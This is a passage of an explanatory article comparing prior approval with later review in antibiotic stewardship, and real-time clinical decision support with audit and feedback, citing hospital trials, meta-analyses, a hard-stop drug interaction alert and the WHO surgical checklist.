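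A hospital therefore has two decisions to check: which drug to start and whether to continue it. Prior approval (pre-authorisation) covers the first, and later review, usually two or three days into treatment, covers the second. Guideline Central, which publishes summaries of clinical guidelines, lists advantages of each. Prior approval prevents unnecessary courses and prompts the doctor to look at earlier test results. Later review gives the reviewer more clinical data, which should make prescribers more willing to take the advice. American guidelines recommend both methods, but many hospitals don't have enough staff for both, and researchers have tried to find out which one those hospitals should choose.

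They usually measure days of therapy. A patient who takes two antibiotics for three days has had six days of therapy, and researchers generally report the total per 1,000 days that patients spend in hospital.

### First prescriptions and continued ones

Tamma, Avdic and colleagues (2016), in *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention*, compared prior approval with later review in 1,508 patients on antibiotics at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. For four months, two medical teams needed prior approval and two others had their prescriptions reviewed later. After a month's break, the teams swapped methods for another four months. Reviews were planned for 48 to 72 hours after treatment began, according to *Infectious Disease*, a list of research grants from Pfizer, which helped to pay for the study. At least two clinicians with training in infectious diseases judged whether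 each patient's treatment followed the hospital's guidelines.

| Patients whose treatment broke the guidelines | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 34% | 41% |
| Later review | 57% | 36% |

Treatment was far better under prior approval on day 1, but slightly better under later review by day 3. Between those days, it improved by 21 percentage points under later review and worsened by 7 points under prior approval. The right drug can change within days, because culture results come back and the guidelines then call for something narrower. Under prior approval, nobody checks the prescription again once the doctor has permission. Each method seems to have improved mainly the decision it examined.

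How much the slow start matters depends on how long treatment lasts. Assuming nothing changes on day 2, 100 patients under prior approval have 109 days of treatment that break the guidelines over the first three days (34 + 34 + 41), and 100 patients under later review have 150. If later review keeps its daily advantage of 5 percentage points, it needs about eight more days to match prior approval's total, and many patients finish treatment sooner than that.

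But this sum ignores treatment that the reviewers stopped altogether, because a patient whose antibiotics end on day 3 has no prescription to assess on day 4. Median use was 8 days of therapy with prior approval and 6 with later review. (Tamma and colleagues give these figures per 1,000 patient-days, but they seem to be days per patient, since more than a quarter of admitted patients received antibiotics.) The percentages also give every breach equal weight, although too weak a drug on day 1 can kill a patient with sepsis, while too broad a drug on day 3 mostly adds to resistance.

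Antibiotic use at Johns Hopkins fell while a team had later review, whichever period that was, and stayed flat while it had prior approval. This is weaker evidence for later review than it appears, because doctors there already had to telephone for approval of restricted drugs before the study began, while later review was new to them. The flat trend shows only that use didn't change when the old system continued. Measuring the effect of prior approval would require removing it without replacing it.

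The methods also covered different prescriptions. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, points out that prior approval generally applies only to certain drugs, while later review can cover all antibiotic use. Some of the fall may have come from drugs that never needed approval, in which case the review's wider scope would explain that part better than its timing.

### Hospitals that would not wait for approval

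Anderson and colleagues set out to run a similar comparison in four community hospitals in North Carolina. Two had no infectious disease physician to consult, and a third had one only one day a week. Before the study began, all four rejected strict prior approval. Their managers believed that doctors didn't want their prescriptions restricted, and the hospitals were unwilling to withhold a first dose unless trained specialists were always available.

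As a compromise, the researchers let doctors give the first dose freely, after which a pharmacist had to approve the drug. This early check ran on weekdays from 7 am to 6 pm. Under the later method, a pharmacist reviewed the prescription after about 72 hours. Two hospitals started with the early check and two with the later one, and they switched after six months. Both checks covered vancomycin, piperacillin-tazobactam and some carbapenems, which hospitals try to use sparingly. Both reviews came after the first dose, when the decision had already taken effect, so the trial compares review near the start of treatment with review on the third day.

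| Share of reviews | After the first dose | At about 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Culture results were available | 27.7% | 52.8% |
| Pharmacist judged the drug inappropriate | 20.4% | 41.0% |
| Pharmacist telephoned the prescriber | 10.9% | 31.0% |
| Advice to narrow or stop treatment | 13.0% | 29.1% |
| Advice to change the dose | 15.9% | 9.6% |
| Prescriber followed all the advice (where given) | 64.1% | 53.5% |
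| Prescriber followed none of it (where given) | 20.8% | 31.0% |

The pharmacists found fault twice as often on the third day as they did early on, when they mostly adjusted doses. A likely reason is that a pharmacist without culture results has little basis for telling a doctor that a drug is too broad. At Johns Hopkins, the experts faulted 57% of the first prescriptions that nobody had approved in advance. The 20% in North Carolina looks low by comparison, although the hospitals and criteria differ. That figure may reflect what the pharmacists could see and felt able to challenge more than how well the doctors prescribed. The pharmacists had received an average of 2.7 hours of training for the role.

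Doctors were less willing to follow the later advice, although it was better informed. Guideline Central's list suggests the opposite. But the advice also differed. Changing a dose is a smaller concession than stopping a drug on the third day, which means altering a course of treatment that the doctor chose and may believe is working. In the simple model's terms, the later reviewers flagged more prescriptions and the doctors heeded a smaller share of the flags. These effects almost cancelled out, so about one review in five led to advice that the doctor followed in full, both after the first dose (284 of 1,456) and at 72 hours (249 of 1,236). The later reviews did produce more decisions to narrow or stop treatment.

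Anderson and colleagues also report that total antibiotic use fell under later review by 40 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days compared with the same months a year earlier (95% confidence interval 9 to 72). Under the early check, it rose by 4 (interval from a fall of 56 to a rise of 65). They conclude that later review is the better choice for hospitals with few specialists. The evidence for this is weaker than the changes suggest, because use was nearly the same in both periods, at 925 with later review and 931 with the early check. The changes differ mostly because use a year earlier was 965 in the months matched to later review and 927 in those matched to the early check.

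Some clinicians avoided the pharmacist's check by choosing drugs outside the study. In surveys at the end of each period, 11 of 43 clinicians (25.6%) admitted doing this at least once during the early-check period, and 14 of 37 (37.8%) during the later-review period. Only about half the clinicians answered, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. The overall rate, nearly a third of those who answered, is harder to dismiss. Each time a clinician did this, the patient dropped off the pharmacist's list, so a reviewer who counts only the prescriptions on that list would miss the avoidance.

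### A hospital that lifted prior approval

Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2016; first printed in 2014) reached the opposite conclusion in *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*. The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania had relied on prior approval alone. In June 2009 it lifted the approval requirement for many drugs and began to review prescriptions of three of them afterwards: cefepime, piperacillin-tazobactam and vancomycin. The study covers 55,336 patients and compares 24 months before the change with 24 months after it.

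Before the change, total use was falling by 9.75 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days each month. Mehta and colleagues report a figure of +9.65 a month for the period afterwards. For broad-spectrum drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes *E. coli*, the two figures are −4.00 and +4.80. Patients also stayed in hospital longer after the change.

Use of the broad-spectrum drugs rose only slowly after the change, by 0.80 a month, according to Jenkins (2015) in *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback*, a commentary on the study. The 4.80 is the difference between that rise and the earlier fall of 4.00 a month. If the figure for total use works the same way, total use almost stopped falling, going from a drop of 9.75 a month to a drop of 0.10.

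The analysis compares the results with a continued fall in use under prior approval. If use had kept falling by 9.75 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days each month, it would have dropped by another 234 over the next two years. No hospital can keep that up indefinitely, and the decline might well have slowed under prior approval too, once the easiest reductions had been made.

Jenkins raises a further difficulty, which is that the use of antifungal drugs stopped falling and began to rise even though the hospital required prior approval for them throughout. The use of other broad-spectrum antibiotics that still needed approval did not change significantly, as expected, while the use of cefepime and piperacillin-tazobactam rose once doctors could order them without approval. Lifting the requirement probably did increase the use of those two drugs, but something else was also raising prescriptions,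 and the study can't separate the two effects.

A later paper from the same hospital complicates that conclusion. In *Impact of Two Different Antimicrobial Stewardship Methods on Frequency of Streamlining*, Lukaszewicz Bushen, Mehta and colleagues (2017) measured how often doctors adjusted treatment for 665 bloodstream infections once the laboratory had identified the bacterium. An adjustment could mean a narrower drug, or a broader one if the bacterium resisted the first choice. Doctors adjusted treatment in 60.7% of cases under later review and 53.2% under prior approval, a difference that could be due to chance. For Gram-negative infections the gap was larger, 51.4% against 35.6%, and statistically significant. For *Staphylococcus aureus*, later review showed no sign of an advantage. A significant result in one subgroup among several is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the results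 on day 3 at Johns Hopkins and at 72 hours in North Carolina.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears if later review makes doctors better at changing treatment and prior approval keeps some courses from starting. Total antibiotic use then depends on which effect is larger in a given hospital. The University of Pennsylvania lifted a restriction on many drugs and replaced it with weekday reviews of only three, while the Johns Hopkins study followed any antibiotic. Antibiotic use will probably rise in a hospital that lifts restrictions on many drugs but reviews only a few.

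The length of the studies may also matter. Each team at Johns Hopkins had later review for four months, when it was new and the researchers were watching, while the reviewers in Philadelphia had to keep doing it for two years.

Two more hospital studies show that the effect of ending prior approval depends on local conditions. *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* found no significant change in the use of restricted drugs after Calgary ended prior approval, allowing for trends in Edmonton, where hospitals don't require it. When pharmacists later reviewed 133 Calgary patients on those drugs, they thought only 13 needed a change. Infectious disease teams were already following many of the others. Removing a check does little harm if doctors already prescribe well, as the break-even calculation would suggest. The same paper cites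 another study in which use rose as soon as approval ended, by 41 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days on ordinary wards and 391 in intensive care.

In South Korea, a doctors' strike led Asan Medical Center to suspend prior approval for carbapenems in early 2024, and use rose. Son, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Augmented Prospective Audit and Feedback in Reducing Carbapenem Use*, describe how the hospital introduced later review that December and strengthened it in January with ward rounds and repeated feedback. Carbapenem use fell by about 31% over the next three months, though part of the fall may be due to the end of disruption from the strike. The paper's more informative comparison covers cases where a doctor didn't follow the first piece of advice. In December, treatment still changed within a week in 6 of 24 such cases. Once reviewers came back to discuss the advice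 after a ward round, treatment changed in 31 of 53. Both sets of advice came after the prescription, so the reviewers' persistence is a likelier explanation for the difference than timing.

Hospitals usually combine early and late checks. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, a survey of American children's hospitals, found that 3 programmes relied mainly on prior approval, 32 on later review and 25 on a mixture. Most of the programmes that relied mainly on later review still required prior approval for carbapenems.

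Jenkins finds it intuitive that combining prior approval with later review should work best, since prior approval can settle the drug and dose, and a review two or three days later can shorten the course. Anderson and colleagues cite a randomised trial in 15 community hospitals that fits this view. Antibiotic use fell most where hospitals had both later review and specialists to oversee strict prior approval. But those hospitals also had the most specialist help, which would probably have helped under any arrangement.

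An early check can also come after the first dose. *Carbapenem-Sparing Antimicrobial Stewardship in Internal Medicine* describes a programme in which the doctor starts treatment freely but the pharmacy supplies the drug for at most seven days. Pharmacists help to reassess the patient on days 3 and 5, and treatment can't continue past the limit without another assessment. The hard stop therefore doesn't delay the first dose, and culture results are usually available by the time it applies. Carbapenem use in the first nine months of 2025 was about 14% lower than a year earlier, but this is a simple before-and-after comparison, and doctors used more of several alternative drugs at the same time.

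### Prompts on the screen and emails once a month

Outside hospitals, the closest thing to a contest between early and late checks is a trial that *JAMA* published in February 2016. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from a news service at the University of Minnesota, describes the trial and its follow-up. The researchers randomised 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three of the following for 18 months:

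- **Suggested alternatives.** When a clinician dealt with a cold, bronchitis or flu, which antibiotics seldom help, the record system offered treatments that were not antibiotics.
- **Accountable justification.** A clinician who prescribed an antibiotic anyway met a prompt to explain why in free text, and the explanation went into the patient's record.
- **Peer comparison.** A monthly email compared the clinician's rate of unnecessary antibiotic prescribing with the rates of the best performers.

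The prompts appeared while the clinician could still change her mind, whereas the email came afterwards and didn't discuss individual patients. Everyone, including the control group, also had some teaching on the guidelines. The table gives the percentage of relevant visits that ended with an unnecessary antibiotic, with 95% confidence intervals for the effects.

| | Start | Month 18 | Effect against control (percentage points) | Start of follow-up | A year later |
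|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) | 4.8% | 6.3% |

While the interventions ran, timing made no visible difference. The written justification had the largest estimated effect, but much of its confidence interval overlaps with that of the monthly email. Both real-time prompts appeared at the same point in the visit, but only the one that asked for a reason had a statistically significant effect. Tetlock's work on accountability would predict this, since the clinician had to write her reasoning where a colleague might read it, while she could still change her decision. However, the estimates for the two prompts are only 2 points apart, and the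 prompt that suggested alternatives narrowly missed significance.

The control group's rate fell by 11 percentage points, and no intervention added a further drop as large. Teaching, prescribers' knowledge that they were in a trial, and a general decline in prescribing could each have contributed. A clinic that adopted the justification prompt and saw its rate drop from 23% to 5% could mistakenly credit the prompt with the whole decline.

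The researchers found no sign that either intervention strengthened or weakened the other's effect. The simple model predicts some overlap, because clinicians who have learned from feedback make fewer mistakes for a prompt to catch. But a trial of 47 practices could easily be too small to detect an overlap of that size.

Differences between the interventions appeared after the researchers ended them. Twelve months later, only the peer-comparison group still had a significantly lower rate than the controls. The researchers, quoted by CIDRAP, suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared from their screens, whereas an email about their own habits may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

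In the raw rates, all three interventions kept part of their effect after a year, not only peer comparison. The peer-comparison group was 9.4 points below the controls at the start of the follow-up and 5.5 points below a year later, so it kept just under 60% of the gap. The suggested alternatives kept 3.0 of 6.8 points (44%), and the justification prompt kept 1.6 of 8.1 (about a fifth). Peer comparison started with the largest gap, which made it easier for the gap to remain significant. The sharp drop in the justification effect is more striking, because it suggests that clinicians had been responding to the demand for an explanation and hadn't changed their minds about antibiotics.

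Feedback may not always have an advantage either. The researchers note that in an earlier trial of audit and feedback on antibiotics, inappropriate prescribing returned to its old level once the feedback ended. The results of both trials also depend on the diagnoses clinicians record. A clinician who records bacterial sinusitis instead of a cold can prescribe the same drug without the visit being counted.

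### Feedback visits in France

*Effect of a Feedback Visit and a Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeanmougin, Larramendy and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these trials, involved 2,501 general practitioners in western France. Representatives of the national health insurer already visit doctors there three or four times a year. The researchers randomised the doctors, by practice, to one of three kinds of visit. In the first group, the representative showed each doctor how their antibiotic prescribing compared with regional and national rates, and left a leaflet on treating cystitis and tonsillitis. The second group got the same feedback and a demonstration of Antibioclic, a free online tool that suggests a treatment in line with French guidelines once the doctor enters the diagnosis. The control group had a visit on another subject.

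Over the following year, doctors who had seen the demonstration prescribed 219 fewer daily doses than the controls (95% confidence interval 99 to 339), a fall of 4.4%. Doctors who received feedback with the leaflet prescribed about 110 fewer, a difference that could have been due to chance (confidence interval 232 fewer to 13 more).

The trial can't establish that decision support doubled the effect of feedback, because Jeanmougin and colleagues compared each kind of visit with the control group and not with the other, and the two intervals overlap heavily. No group received the tool alone. The researchers also couldn't measure whether anyone used Antibioclic after the visit, and many doctors in the region had already been using it. The demonstration may therefore have worked by getting doctors to consult the tool, or by making the visit more useful.

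Antibioclic is also a different kind of early help from the prompts in Boston and Los Angeles. It advises doctors who consult it and doesn't comment on decisions they have made. This means there are no alerts for them to ignore, but the tool won't catch mistakes by doctors who feel sure and don't consult it.

One strength of the trial is that the doctors didn't know they were in a study, so they had no incentive to perform for the researchers. Another is that the analysis kept all doctors in their randomly assigned groups, even though about a quarter of the planned visits never took place. The effect of a visit on a doctor who received one is therefore probably somewhat larger than 4.4%. But the insurance database contains no diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the doses avoided were the unnecessary ones. The French covid-19 lockdown also fell in the middle of the follow-up year, when antibiotic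 use dropped sharply everywhere.

### Emergency scans

Scans would allow a cleaner test of timing than antibiotic orders, which early reviewers have to judge without the culture results. At night, emergency doctors often act on their own reading of an X-ray, and a radiologist reads it the next morning. A hospital could randomise patients so that the same radiologists read some X-rays at once and the rest the next day. The radiologists would see the same image either way, so the delay itself would account for most of any difference in patients' outcomes.

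The harm from waiting would depend on the finding. A patient with a missed hairline fracture can come back for a cast the next day, but a patient with a missed brain bleed may die overnight. Averaged over all scans, the benefit of immediate reading could look small even if it saved a few lives, so the trial would need to be large or focus on dangerous findings to detect that benefit.

Few randomised studies compare early and late checks directly, and those that do test the timing of a human expert's report. As of 2026, no trial appears to have had the same AI adviser comment on some decisions before they take effect and on others afterwards. Experiments that vary the timing of AI advice, such as Fogliato and colleagues' test with veterinary radiologists, still give all of the advice before the final answer.

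### Small numbers and human reviewers

None of the hospital studies randomised individual doctors or patients to an early or a late check. The Johns Hopkins study included four teams, the North Carolina trial included four hospitals, and the studies in Philadelphia, Calgary and Seoul followed single cities or hospitals through a change of policy. The North Carolina protocol, the Antibacterial Resistance Leadership Group's *A Multicenter, Three-Stage Cluster-Randomized Historically Controlled Crossover Trial* (2014), has randomisation in its title, but the trial is described as nonrandomised in the published paper. With only four hospitals, the label makes little practical difference, because a drug shortage at one of them, which did happen, can distort the result however the researchers assigned the groups. The American and French trials in primary care did randomise many practices, but they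 compared packages that differed in content as well as timing.

Human reviewers also impose limits that software wouldn't. The pharmacists in North Carolina reached only 31% of eligible patients. ContagionLive's *Antimicrobial Stewardship Processes Streamlined with Software* reports that doctors at the University of Pennsylvania used to request approval by pager, and that requests sent outside the service's hours went unanswered. The hospital introduced an electronic request system in January 2017. An AI adviser could read every order within seconds, at any hour, and read it again on the third day, so a hospital would no longer have to choose a method based on staffing. The doctor's attention would still be limited, and each additional comment would take up some of it.

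Unlike a comment on a screen, though, a specialist can come back and talk the advice through. In Seoul, doctors who had ignored advice were much more likely to follow it after a colleague did this. Rates of compliance with software will therefore probably differ from those in these studies. The effect of the laboratory results is more likely to apply to software too. Until the culture is back, an AI adviser can't identify the patient's bacterium any better than a pharmacist can, so a second look on day 3 will be worth having whether a person or software did the first.

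## Trials of each method on its own

Few trials compare checking in real time with checking afterwards, but hundreds compare one or the other with ordinary practice. Researchers have pooled the trials of each method and found that with either one, on average, about six more patients in every hundred get the care that the tool or audit recommends.

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials of decision support with about 1.2 million patients. They included only on-screen tools that advised clinicians while they were dealing with the patient, so all the tools worked in real time. The 2025 edition of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, covers 292 randomised studies of later review, of which 177 contributed to the average. Cochrane is an international organisation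 that reviews medical evidence. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Decision support | Audit and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trials behind the average | 122 | 177 |
| Mean gain, in percentage points | 5.8 (4.0 to 7.6) | 6.2 (4.1 to 8.2) |
| Odds ratio | 1.43 (1.30 to 1.58) | 1.47 (1.31 to 1.64) |
| Best quarter of results | 10 to 62 points | 8.6 points or more |
| Latest search for trials | August 2019 | June 2020 |

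The gap between 5.8 and 6.2 is much too small to rank the methods. The intervals are so wide that these averages are consistent with either method being better by two points.

The mean also overstates the gain from a typical feedback scheme, because a minority of large successes pulls it up. The median gain from audit and feedback was only 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss. Decision support also has outliers, including one trial with a gain of 62 points.

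### Why similar averages don't make the methods equal

The two sets of trials started from different baselines. Among the control groups in Kwan and colleagues' trials, a median of 39.4% of patients received the recommended care. Both reviews found larger gains where practice was initially poor, which is partly arithmetic. An odds ratio of 1.45, about what both methods achieved, would raise a rate of 40% to 49%, but a rate of 90% only to 93%. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) A method tested on neglected tasks will therefore look better than an equally good one tested on tasks that clinicians already do well.

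*Clinical decision support systems for maternity care*, a newer review, describes an extreme case in which one simple tool raised the share of eligible new mothers who were vaccinated from 0% to 59%. The hospital had a vaccination policy that nobody was following, and the tool changed the staff's routine so that they followed it. There is no reason to expect a similar gain from an alert about a task that clinicians already remember nine times in ten.

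The added interventions differ too. In the Cochrane review, 56% of the study arms also included teaching and 15% included reminders, and studies with more of these added interventions reported larger effects. Part of the 6.2 points may therefore come from the teaching, and some may even come from real-time checking, since a reminder can reach a clinician as she decides. Decision support trials also added other interventions, so subtracting one average from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of timing.

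The results also varied widely. Kwan and colleagues found that I², a standard measure of heterogeneity, was 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation between trials reflects real differences and the rest is chance. They acknowledge that pooling such varied results is usually inadvisable, but they did so to show how little guidance more than a hundred trials provide about when decision support is worth having. Small trials reported gains 3.7 points larger than those in large trials, which can be a sign that small trials with disappointing results are not published.

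They think the average is modest partly because hospitals choose alerts for being easy to install, without asking whether an alert addresses the cause of the problem. Their example is a pop-up about the approved uses of a broad-spectrum antibiotic. A doctor with a very sick patient is worried about the next few hours, and a message about resistance in the wider population doesn't address that worry. They think an antibiotic review team would do more good there than an interruption.

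### From recommended care to healthier patients

In the simple model, the real-time check removed 39 of 100 errors. The effect was smaller in Kwan and colleagues' trials, where about 61 in 100 control patients went without the recommended care and decision support reduced that number by about 6, or one in ten. Some of the remaining 55 may have had good reasons to go without, because a recommendation written for most patients won't suit all of them. Even so, the model's invented values made the real-time check look more effective than decision support was in these trials.

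The effect on patients was even smaller. In the thirty trials that reported clinical endpoints, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure or had a bleed, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from −0.7 to 1.9. In an editorial on the review, Sarkar and Samal call the current performance of decision support disappointing.

A gain of 0.3 points is roughly what we would expect if the recommended care makes a difference to one patient in 20, since 5.8 divided by 20 is 0.29. A gain that small is also nearly impossible to detect in a single trial. If half the patients reach the target without help, a trial would need more than 400,000 people in each group to have a good chance of telling 50% from 50.3%. So the small figure doesn't prove that decision support leaves patients no better off. But a hospital should consider how strongly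 the recommended step affects health before it adds an alert, because six more vaccinations per hundred patients are worth having and six more completed forms may not be.

Cochrane's averages are for professional practice alone, so there is no matching figure for what audit and feedback did for patients.

### Features of the more successful trials

Decision support that made clinicians acknowledge the advice and record a reason for not following it had effects 4.8 points larger than decision support that didn't (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 9.6). Tools that let clinicians carry out the recommended action from within the alert had effects 4.4 points larger than tools that didn't (0.9 to 7.9). Each of these differences is nearly as large as the average effect of decision support.

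But both come from comparing trials one feature at a time, and the trials differed in many other ways. When Kwan and colleagues considered several features together, only low starting performance and a pediatric setting remained in the final model, and these left most of the variation unexplained. The interval for giving a reason also comes very close to zero.

I would still take the finding about reasons seriously, because other evidence supports it. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites an analysis of 162 randomised trials in which the more successful systems tended to require a justification for overriding advice. That analysis is separate from Kwan and colleagues' averages, which the review also relies on. The review misquotes their gain in clinical endpoints as 3%, ten times too high. Written justification also had the largest estimated effect in the Boston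 and Los Angeles antibiotic trial while the prompts were running.

Cochrane reports larger effects from feedback when the data described the individual clinician instead of her team, when they compared her with top performers or a benchmark, and when they came with an action plan. Comparison with the average of all peers showed no significant benefit. A clinician who learns that she is average has little reason to change, even if the average is poor. Effects were also larger when a respected local colleague was involved and when the feedback was interactive instead of only written.

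Most of these findings have the same weakness as those for decision support. A few are better supported, because some trials randomised clinicians to different versions of feedback. In those trials, feedback worked better when it compared clinicians with their peers, and when it helped them identify the most important problems and act on them.

One finding about feedback has reversed between Cochrane editions, so the others may be fragile too. The previous edition had 140 trials and a median gain of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. That edition linked repeated feedback to larger effects, but the current one links it to smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. Perhaps schemes that send reports every month tend to be the automated ones that nobody discusses. A manager who had redesigned an audit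 around the earlier finding could no longer be confident that the redesign had helped.

### Advice that clinicians don't use

An alert can't improve a decision if the clinician never reads it. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) collected trials of tools that clinicians were free to ignore. Average uptake, the share of opportunities in which clinicians used a tool, was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2 to 47.1).

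Uptake was 26.1% when researchers counted single events, such as alerts, and 65.6% when they counted clinicians who had used the tool at least once during the trial. By the second measure, about a third of clinicians never tried it. The true rates may well be lower, because only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, and researchers have more reason to publish high uptake than low uptake.

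If all of the average gain of 5.8 points came from the third of occasions when clinicians used the tool, the gain on those occasions would be about 17 points. I wouldn't rely on that number, because the two reviews cover different sets of trials and clinicians may consult a tool mostly when they are already inclined to change their minds. They may also learn something from the tool and apply it later without opening the tool again. Still, a tool with a small average effect may be giving useful advice that few people read.

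As with alert fatigue in the simple model, a tool that clinicians seldom open does little good but is unlikely to do much harm. This may be one reason hospitals keep so many such tools.

The two predictors of higher uptake were that the developers had checked beforehand whether the patient data the tool needed were available and reliable, and that they had dealt with other obstacles to the behaviour they wanted, such as the price of a drug. If the patient can't afford the medicine, the doctor has no reason to read an alert that recommends it. No feature of the advice or the software's design clearly predicted uptake. Kouri and colleagues treat their analysis as exploratory.

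Kwan and colleagues argue that even the best algorithm will have the same modest effects if it reaches clinicians as an alert. They made this prediction in 2020, before generative AI could comment on a whole consultation. Clinicians might give more attention to a tool that raises fewer false alarms, but busy ones won't necessarily stop to read advice just because it is better.

### A hard stop that went too far

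One response to ignored alerts is to make them very hard to get past. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) begin by noting that drug interaction alerts had achieved only modest results because clinicians seldom responded to them. In another trial published the same year, Strom's team tested an alert that was close to a hard stop.

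The alert warned about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding. It blocked clinicians from ordering one drug for a patient already taking the other, and they usually had to call the pharmacy to get past it. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

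Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that 342 of about 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs set off an alert. Clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board halted the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed. Two needed warfarin and two needed the antibiotic, and none were harmed.

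Clinicians in the hard-stop group received 194 alerts and dropped 111 of those orders. They would have dropped about 26 if they had responded like the control group. The block therefore seems to have prevented about 85 risky combinations and delayed four treatments. Assuming a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the block did more good than harm if at least one in 21 of the prevented combinations would have caused such a bleed. The trial didn't measure bleeding, so its results can't settle whether the block did more good than harm.

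The measure of success was also flawed. If a clinician gave up on ordering a drug her patient needed because of the block, that would have counted as a desired response. The four delays may therefore have been recorded as successes, and a hospital that watched only the response rate would have had no reason to stop.

### Reviewing antibiotics before patients go home

Human reviewers avoid some of these problems because a pharmacist can ask why a doctor wants a drug, but their reviews may still change little. In *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, Livorsi, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a review of antibiotics across 21,842 admissions at 10 American hospitals. Prescriptions that patients take home account for at least 40% of the antibiotic exposure from a hospital stay, and few hospitals check them.

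The title uses the usual name for a form of later review, but in this trial the advice came before the patients left hospital. Specialists and pharmacists looked at patients who were on antibiotics and likely to leave within 48 hours, then advised their doctors. This was a second look at the hospital treatment but a real-time check on the take-home prescription, which was the decision the trial set out to improve.

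The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which hospitals all start without the intervention and adopt it one at a time in random order. After 24 weeks, the hospitals began the reviews at two-week intervals until all ten were doing them. This let the researchers separate the effect of the reviews from changes happening everywhere.

Before the reviews, 21.9% of patients went home with antibiotics, and 21.8% did so once the reviews had begun (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.05). Courses didn't get shorter either. Review teams nevertheless believed that doctors had accepted 90.4% of their 1,578 recommendations, and 34 of the 36 prescribers who answered a question about the scheme thought it had improved prescribing.

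Part of the explanation is that few recommendations could have changed the main result. Only 207 were to stop an antibiotic, in a review period covering 7,554 admissions. If doctors had followed all 207, the share of patients leaving with antibiotics would have fallen by at most 2.7 percentage points, and the confidence interval includes a fall of about that size. Most of the other advice was about the length of treatment, the choice of drug or the dose, and following advice on drug or dose need not change either headline number.

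The researchers read the records of 434 patients with common, uncomplicated infections and found that the share given the right drug for the right length of time rose from 46.2% to 58.8%. But they had excluded about half the patients with those infections, largely because their cases were too complicated, so the gain may apply only to easier decisions.

Timing caused problems even though the check was designed around it. The teams worked weekday working hours, but a fifth of the patients went home at a weekend. Seven of 36 prescribers said that advice did not usually arrive in time to change the prescription. Some doctors may also have agreed with the advice but forgotten it when they wrote the discharge order a day later. An earlier, non-randomised trial avoided this by having the pharmacist enter the agreed order for the doctor to sign, much like an alert that lets the clinician act on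 the spot, and appropriate prescribing more than doubled.

Eight of the ten hospitals already reviewed antibiotics earlier in the stay, which left less to find in a final check. Six months after the trial, only one hospital still did the final check. Four others had moved their advice about take-home antibiotics to earlier in the stay.

### The surgical checklist

The best-known real-time check in medicine is the surgical safety checklist that the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. It uses no software. Someone reads its 19 items aloud in three stages, and the team answers.

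- **Sign-in**, before anaesthesia. The team confirms who the patient is, which operation is planned and where on the body, and asks about allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of heavy bleeding.
- **Time-out**, before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient and the site again. Surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses say what could go wrong, and they check whether the patient has had preventive antibiotics.
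- **Sign-out**, before the patient leaves the operating room. The team counts instruments and sponges, checks the labels on specimens and discusses the recovery.

With a checklist, every team answers the same questions about every patient, whereas an alert appears only when a case looks wrong. A checklist takes only a few minutes and raises hardly any false alarms, but people who have answered "yes" many times may start answering without looking.

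In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight cities, including Toronto, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients operated on before their hospital adopted the checklist with 3,955 operated on afterwards. Complications fell by more than a third and deaths by almost half. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

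A much larger test took place in Ontario, where almost all hospitals adopted a surgical checklist between 2008 and 2010. From July 2010, the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, with more than 200,000 operations in all, and adjusted for differences in patients and procedures.

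| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cities: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Eight cities: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario, inpatients only: deaths | 1.71% | 1.58% |

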